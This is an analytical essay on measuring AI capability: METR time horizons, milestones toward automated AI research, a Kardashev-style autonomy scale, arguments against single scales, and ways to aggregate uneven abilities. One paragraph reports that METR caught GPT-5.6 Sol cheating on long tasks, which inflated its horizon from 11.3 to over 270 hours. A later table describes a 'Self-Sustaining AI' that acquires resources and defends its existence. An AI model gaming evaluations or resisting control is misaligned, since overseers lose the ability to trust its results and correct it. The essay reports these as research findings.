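Horizons have grown quickly. All five estimates below are METR's, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) is the source for the last one.

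| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the previous paragraph mainly because METR changed its tasks.

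### When the tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the best model of April 2026 at 17 hours. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

The next problem was cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it measured a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the same attempts as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The lower figure is the better guide to what the model can do without cheating, but the gap shows how much the horizon can depend on one scoring rule.

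Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

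Huxiu reports time horizons for GPT-6 Astra of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas for GPT-5 it was nearly a fifth. If the two tests are comparable, the newer model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so it can do some very long tasks but still fails at some fairly short ones.

### What a time horizon means

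METR stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Adding up short tasks does not give a longer horizon either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them separately.

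The human times come from people new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows the code might need much less than eight hours for a task at an eight-hour horizon. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between fields. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that even models that seem too capable for METR's tasks to measure at 50% reliability have plenty of room to improve on those tasks at 80% or 95%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring 99% reliability would require many more very short tasks, where a few broken tasks could distort the result. GPT-5's fitted curve would put its 99% horizon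 at about half a minute, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends partly on whether a second attempt helps. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. An employer who could easily check the work could gain from repeated attempts only on the tasks where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded.

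The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

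Even so, the measured trend depends on the starting date chosen. In the January 2026 analysis, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Minutes have a true zero and equal units, but measuring AI ability in minutes doesn't give it those properties.

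There is also evidence that the figures overstate what AI does in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At 80% success, the tasks that AI handled inside OpenAI were much shorter than the extrapolations predicted, and grew more slowly between June and October 2026. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's unrealistic tasks and small sample of testers make its results almost meaningless. That seems too strong, since a model that completes a well-defined 12-hour programming task has done something useful. But the horizon is better evidence of how fast AI is improving at checkable software work than of its general intelligence.

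### Milestones in automating AI research

Some forecasters think AI research matters far more than other kinds of work, because AI that can do it could speed up the development of its own successors. This is the feedback loop behind Good's "intelligence explosion". A scale can therefore use AI research as its main milestone, even if AI is still bad at many other jobs.

"AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has stages of this kind. One of its contributors summarises them in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence follows by early 2028.

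Later forecasts separate milestones that are often combined under the term "human level". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research and development from AI that can do every digital task, and puts the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. OpenAI has a similar type of goal, to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

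METR has tried to measure progress towards these milestones in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR's first test used a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

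In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. Employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this number came from interviews and informal polls. The two figures could both be accurate, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run. The 1.9 figure depends on the assumption that the benchmark's scale has equal steps.

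Whether progress is ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario depends on the milestone. In 2025, tdko thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Zvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

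### A Kardashev-style scale of autonomy

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) adapts his idea to autonomous AI (AAI), with levels from AAI-0 to AAI-5. AAI-0 is software that follows a fixed script, AAI-1 is a language model that uses tools, AAI-2 is a system that improves itself, AAI-3 is "baby AGI", AAI-4 is full AGI and AAI-5 is superintelligence. Chojecki wants to replace ladders like OpenAI's, which describe stages in words, with testable thresholds.

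The scale has ten axes, each with a score from 0 to 1.

| Axis | What it measures | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions without interruption | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | Share of task families done well enough | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | How well it retains and retrieves information over days | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
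| Tool economy | Range of tools it can use, even when they change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | Improvements it makes to itself | Above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sociality | Gain from using several agents on the same budget | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Reliability and safety of a robot | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
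| Economic throughput | Tasks completed to standard per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The index is a weighted geometric mean of the scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary average. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Chojecki sets self-revision at zero for the two lowest levels, AAI-0 and AAI-1, so every system at those levels scores zero and the index cannot distinguish a simple script from a capable agent.

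The self-improvement coefficient, *κ*, is how much the index rises for each unit of resources the system spends:

*κ* = change in index / resources spent

If a system raises its index from 0.60 to 0.63 by spending $1,000, *κ* is 0.00003 per dollar. AAI-2 requires *κ* to stay above zero for at least seven days in one domain. AAI-3 requires *κ* to reach a higher threshold in several domains. Chojecki has testers choose that threshold in advance, so two groups could disagree about which systems qualify.

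There are also two tests of independence. AAI-2 requires a system to keep at least 80% of its index for seven days, without human help, while websites and software libraries change. AAI-3 requires it to find and install a new kind of tool and do better because of it. Testers then disable the tool to check that the improvement disappears. These tests are the most useful part of Chojecki's proposal, because they separate a system that improves itself from one whose developers keep improving it. They also make AAI-4 quite different from AGI in OpenAI's charter, since an AI that did every job as well as a professional but never improved itself would count as AGI without reaching AAI-4.

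Chojecki's illustrations use synthetic data, so nobody can yet say where real systems fall. Sixteen days later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) changed the levels. It described AAI-2 as a broadly capable assistant with a short memory and defined AAI-4 by sustained self-improvement.

The first paper includes a theorem that an AAI-3 system will become superintelligent in a finite time if, among other conditions, its rate of self-improvement keeps rising, it never stops using resources, and every score below its threshold rises by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources used. The conclusion follows largely from the last condition. For example, if planning has to go from 0.7 to 0.9 and always gains at least 0.001 per unit, it will get there within 200 units. The condition on self-improvement can't hold forever, because the index has a maximum of 1 and a rate that never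 fell would eventually take it above that.

The theorem therefore does not show whether real systems would run into diminishing returns before they reached the higher levels. METR's investigation of Anthropic is more informative on this question. Zvi reports that it found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

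## The case against placing AI systems on one scale

Some critics object to ranking AI systems by general ability at all, whether by percentiles, test scores or kinds of work. They make three arguments, which people often conflate, although it is possible to accept one and reject the others. The first is that intelligence consists of many abilities with no common order. The second is that human intelligence is so specialised that the "general" in AGI refers to nothing. The third is that a system's level is weak evidence of its effects on the world.

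### Many abilities without a common order

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which ranked fish below reptiles and reptiles below people. That ladder was a mistake, because every living species has an equally long line of ancestors. Kelly thinks intelligence has no ladder either. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Scientists can measure many kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure for ranking a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, so Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

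The premise has an exact form. Suppose testers score two systems on *n* abilities. If one system scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, it is better however much each ability counts. Otherwise, the order depends on the weights. If the abilities were unrelated and ties never happened, each system would have an even chance of leading on each ability. The chance that one of them led on all of them would be

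2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

For ten abilities, that is one in 512, so very few pairs of systems would have a natural order.

The abilities of AI models are related, however, and some pairs of models can be ranked whatever positive weights the abilities are given. On the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven and the same on three, so it ranks ahead under any such weights.

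Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs different skills to run, throw and hit, yet every major-league player is far better than an ordinary amateur at all three. An AI could likewise be better than people at every mental ability, even if those abilities had nothing in common. One reader objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has such a clear list for intelligence. Without one, the claim that an AI is "smarter than humans" is harder to verify, but it is still meaningful.

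The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure, but they deny that anyone can turn general intelligence into a single number without making arbitrary choices. A researcher could list every type of mental task, weight them, subtract points for serious gaps, and arrive at an intelligence of, say, 3.56. But another list with other weights could be about as plausible and give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would therefore drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

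Critics of a single scale are right that a precise overall score depends on someone's choices, but a ranking may depend on them much less. If one system scores 90, 90 and 40 on three abilities and another scores 60, 60 and 50, the first has the higher weighted average unless the third ability gets at least three-quarters of the weight, so people with quite different priorities could agree on that order.

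People have varied talents too, and ranking them is still useful. An entrance exam cannot show whether a physicist is more intelligent than a novelist, but it can help to predict who will pass the course. This may work only because human abilities tend to go together, which might not be true of machines. For software tasks, though, a rough scale has worked for machines as well. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, report that METR's 50% time horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Throughout, the 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a ratio that stable, one number is enough for a fair estimate of a model's chance of completing a task of a given length. (GPT-6 Astra, with its lower ratio, is an exception.)

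Kelly claimed that there was no evidence of exponential progress in AI by any measure, but the same figures now provide some. A 240-fold increase in about three years is exponential growth on at least one measure, even if minutes of human work are not units of intelligence. Kelly also predicted that no single system would do everything better than people, and that was still true in late 2026.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single test. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. A high IQ score likewise doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities beyond the kind of puzzle on the test.

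For example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models to build a web app for practising chess positions one move from checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but often set up impossible positions. Mineault and colleagues thought newer models might fix this, and the three they tested were about a year old by December 2026, so the example is weak evidence about current AI. Even when it was new, it showed that the models were bad at checking their own work, but they could still have been very good at other tasks.

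### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. One of his examples is chess, which he says people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves. Computers easily beat the best human players.

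LeCun had said much the same years earlier. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that one can talk about rat-level or human-level intelligence but not about AGI. The paper agrees that people are not general but concludes that an AGI could be general and would have abilities that no person could ever learn.

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

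LeCun answered at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even three signals that are each either on or off can form eight patterns, and there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, ways to sort those patterns into two groups. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each were either on or off, there would be 2<sup>2<sup>1,000,000</sup></sup> ways to sort the patterns that one eye could send, and a brain could learn almost none of them.

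Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings, and any rule for predicting the last digit is right for exactly four. But if only 000, 111, 010 and 101 ever occur, the rule "repeat the first digit" is always right. The real world is also highly structured, so a system could do well on a very wide range of real tasks without being good at every conceivable one.

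LeCun is right that people are not universal problem solvers, but Hassabis never claimed that they were. Hassabis's definition is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a program that tried every explanation of its data could learn an enormous amount, and nobody would call it AGI. Most grading schemes use "general" to mean something between these two extremes, the ability to do a wide range of the tasks that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues call such definitions inconsistent because they are limited to what humans can do. This is mainly an objection to the word, but they reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field. Researchers who think of people as general may aim only to imitate them.

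Goldfeder and colleagues think AI should specialise, because a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse at each task than a specialist. Kelly makes a similar claim about all minds. AlphaFold is evidence for this view, but Claude, a general-purpose model, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which no specialised mathematics program had managed. A general system can also use a specialised one as a tool. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system might match specialists by developing specialised parts internally. That makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could attribute any generalist's success to such parts.

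They also claim that the errors of language models build up exponentially as their answers get longer. These models write one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all right is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model gets each piece of an answer wrong 1% of the time, a 1,000-piece answer would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, a model's 80% time horizon would be about 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Mineault and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.2 for models since GPT-4, which suggests that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The ratio for people is 0.04, so models still seem much worse than people at recovering from mistakes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis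 is a more striking counterexample. It was millions of lines long at first, and the computer that checked it would have rejected it if a single invalid step had remained.

LeCun also says that robots still can't do what any cat can. This is a form of Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for AI as Normal Technology, calls the paradox "neither true nor useful". The AI results of autumn 2026 in mathematics, software and games do not settle LeCun's claim, because none involved a robot.

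Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure how quickly it learns. This scale would still use people as a reference point, and someone would still have to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful.

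LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the word but made similar judgements about the AI of early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. By the time of The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he thought AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made his point about breakthroughs out of date, but not the one about learning.

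### Do levels predict effects on the world?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable but doubt that much would happen when it reached any particular level. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion made the Manhattan Project's success obvious, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. They expect that AGI would arrive without an obvious sign and have no immediate impact.

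Part of their reasoning is historical. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Kelly similarly argues that nobody can cure cancer just by thinking, because experiments on living things take time. The 2026 achievements in mathematics do not contradict this, because a proof requires no experiments.

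Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. An AI might know enough to be an excellent medical researcher but could not do the job without permission to run large experiments on patients. Morris and colleagues deliberately ignore such obstacles when they grade a system. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these obstacles largely determine a system's effects, so nobody can infer those effects from its level. They also argue that laboratory tests cannot reproduce the messiness of real work, and conclude that people could recognise AGI, in the sense that matters for the economy, only in retrospect.

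A high level on a capability scale is not enough to transform the world, but it may still be necessary. A system that cannot do a job will not replace the people who do it, even if their employers want it to. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Such an AI would be close to AGI in ability, even if people allowed it only to give advice. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats "normal technology" as one of two schools of thought and calls for public oversight in proportion to AI's capabilities, which would require some way to measure them.

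Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of what AI can't do are now out of date. They wrote that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. About two months later, OpenAI launched a general agent that could browse websites and book trips, although such agents can still make mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also called language models mediocre at chess, but predicted that a better version of o3 would get round this by downloading a chess program. GPT-6 Astra has since gone further by writing its own tools while playing unfamiliar games. They also said that models could not learn new skills from experience without retraining, which is still true.

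Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. They expected bottlenecks such as computing costs and the collection of real-world data to limit any acceleration. METR's investigation at Anthropic has since found faster progress and no strong bottlenecks, which makes their doubts harder to defend. They had conceded that they could be wrong about this, and recommended early-warning systems for self-improvement. But they think AGI would be the wrong thing to watch for, because either AGI or self-improving AI could come long before the other.

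*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that pursuing AGI worsens six traps researchers face when choosing their goals.

| Trap | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | News reports that treat the meaning of AGI as settled |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Calling a model's ability to link objects to a scene "imagination" |
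| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present choices about values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck determines the goal | Chasing the top score on a benchmark |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on "generality" and put off deciding what a system is for | A "universal" system with no normal conditions in which to test it |
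| Normalised exclusion | Most of the people affected have no say in the goal | A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |

The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, with more communities and academic disciplines helping to choose them. It considers the reply that researchers could avoid the traps by defining AGI better, and accepts that Morris and colleagues have partly done so. But it argues that even a good definition would leave the field with a single goal, and that the word "intelligence" would still attract hype. This is a reasonable case against making AGI the purpose of AI research, but a weaker one against measuring general ability, which researchers can do without making it their goal.

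### Naming particular capabilities

All three arguments support describing AI systems by specific capabilities, either alongside general levels or instead of them. Hendrycks and colleagues define seven types of AI that they consider strategically important, and note that some could arrive before or after AGI. The last column of this table describes how each type could arrive out of order.

| Type | What it can do | How it might arrive out of order |
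|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | After AGI, since most well-educated adults could not do this |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids | Before AGI, as a system with excellent coding but poor memory |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence | After superintelligence, if people kept control of the computers |
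| AGI | Match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind | After Recursive AI, if that system had poor hearing or vision |
| Recursive AI | Do all AI research and development without people, leading to much more advanced AI | Before AGI, since the work does not require every human ability |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people's mental performance in virtually all domains of interest | Before Pandemic AI, if it had no access to a laboratory |
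| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | Long after superintelligence, if robots stayed expensive |

Some of the types are related. A superintelligence would almost certainly meet the definition of AGI, and Recursive AI could lead quickly to superintelligence. But the seven need not all arrive in the order of the table.

Progress towards different kinds of advanced AI was already uneven in 2026. The AI system that found flaws in the Linux kernel was a step towards Cyberwarfare AI, though finding flaws is only part of an attack. People still ran the research at Anthropic, so its models were not yet Recursive AI. The AI shopkeeper in San Francisco was a long way from being self-sustaining. A single grade would hide differences that matter to anyone deciding which precautions to take first. Some AI companies' safety policies already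 set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

This approach has its own difficulties. The definitions contain vague terms such as "sophisticated" and "almost all", so each type still needs a test and a pass mark. Each type also depends on several abilities. Pandemic AI, for example, needs biological knowledge, planning and some way to do or direct laboratory work, and a system might have only two of these. Finally, a list of dangerous capabilities covers only those that somebody has thought of. A rough measure of general ability can still give warning that systems are improving generally, including in capabilities that nobody has listed.

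## Can uneven abilities be combined into one grade?

Even a rough measure of general ability needs a rule for combining scores on separate abilities, and the choice of rule can determine which system ranks higher. Suppose System A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, while System B scores 60 on all three. System A ranks higher by the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average (63 to 60), but lower by the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product (43 to 60).

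The two means differ in compensability, which is how much strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If System A's score on the third ability fell from 10 to 0, its arithmetic mean would still be 60, the same as System B's, but its geometric mean would be zero.

One system outranks another under every sensible rule for combining abilities into a grade only if it is at least as good at every ability. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues examined, but the size of its lead varies widely depending on the rule.

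### How far strength may offset weakness

The total that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5, 57%, is an arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that such a total can make a system look general even if it completely lacks an essential ability. In people, abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. Fourati therefore turns to a family of averages called generalised means:

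*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Each *s* is the score on one ability, and the exponent *p* controls compensability. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more.

| *p* | Usual name | System A (90, 90, 10) | System B (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 63 | 60 |
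| 0.5 | – | 54 | 60 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 43 | 60 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 25 | 60 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 10 | 60 |

System A leads only when *p* is above about 0.8, and nothing in the scores themselves indicates which value of *p* is right.

Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the minimum too strict to track progress, since the minimum does not change until the weakest ability improves. The proposed solution is to average *M<sub>p</sub>* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this integrated measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of the published 57%, which makes little difference.)

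### What to do about a zero

GPT-5 scores zero for storing new long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero too. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001, on a scale where 1 is full marks, and describes this value as the lowest detectable ability. The choice of replacement value greatly changes the geometric mean, as the figures below show. They are new calculations from the published ability scores, not Fourati's own results.

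| Value used instead of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-4's geometric mean | GPT-5's score as a multiple of GPT-4's | GPT-5's integrated measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 15% | 0.2% | 66 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 3.7% | 8 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 9.3% | 4 | 36% |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. The tenth root of 1,000 is about 2, so making the placeholder a thousand times larger doubles GPT-5's result. Probably no memory test could distinguish a millionth of full ability from a thousandth. The integrated measure is less sensitive to the placeholder, but it still rises by more than half from the top row to the bottom. With the smallest placeholder, negative values of *p* make up half the range but contribute less than one percentage point to the total, because the averages there are close to zero.

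A score such as 24% therefore depends on the range of exponents and the placeholder as well as on the model. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 with any range and placeholder, but that was already clear from the ability scores.

Fourati offers some outside evidence for the integrated measure. GPT-5 scores 24% on it, fairly close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4 scores 7%, close to its 6% on another hard reasoning benchmark. But the scales are unrelated, so these matches could be coincidence. Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, but that score did not show that its abilities had become balanced or that it could store new memories.

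Strict rules also give odd results for people. With Fourati's placeholder, someone deaf from birth with full marks on the other nine abilities would have a geometric mean of 25%. The arithmetic mean of 90% seems to describe that person much better. Being unable to form new memories is far more limiting than being deaf, so the right amount of compensation probably varies between abilities, which a single exponent cannot reflect.

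Graders can apply the rule to broad abilities or to the skills within them. In an appendix, Fourati combines the skills within each of GPT-5's abilities with a geometric mean that keeps the original weights. The reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and the hearing score from 60% to about 1%. Longer lists of skills are more likely to contain a zero, so a strict rule can lower a system's score simply because someone tested it in more detail.

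These calculations are more useful for finding which improvement would matter most. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage but is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be 60%, only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. Fourati accepts that no single number captures intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside stricter measures.

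### Measuring the unevenness itself

Another option is to report a system's unevenness separately from its average. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a "jaggedness index" for this purpose in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Meredith Ringel Morris led both this paper and the work on "Levels of AGI".

The calculation starts by comparing a model with people on each task:

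*z* = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the human average. The researchers suggest limiting *z* to between −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot dominate the result. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks. A system with the same *z* on every task has a *J* of zero, even if it is far worse than people at all of them.

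Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | *z* for mathematics | *z* for puzzles | Average *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these two tasks, the newer model is stronger and its abilities are more even. But the index also depends on the tests' maximum scores. A perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in the mathematics competition but only 1.6 in the puzzles, so a system with perfect scores on both would still have a *J* of about 0.47. The human scores also come from different groups, experts for the mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. Morris and colleagues use the two tests as an illustration and do not endorse them.

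A full profile would need many more tasks. A list of mental abilities has perhaps 10 to 20 headings, which is manageable, but users may not know what a weakness in one of them means in practice. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there are far too many. One American database lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. A profile could also cover the tasks people already use AI for, but those change as the technology spreads.

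Morris and colleagues now describe the level of AGI as a "floor" of general ability, with spikes of greater ability above it. Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2023 scheme, which required a system to reach a level only on most tasks. They suggest that a rising floor could be a sign of danger, because an elaborate attack requires several skills at once. They also expect uneven systems to complement workers, who can fill the gaps, and more even systems to replace workers quickly once those systems become cheaper. Researchers have yet to test these hypotheses with the index.

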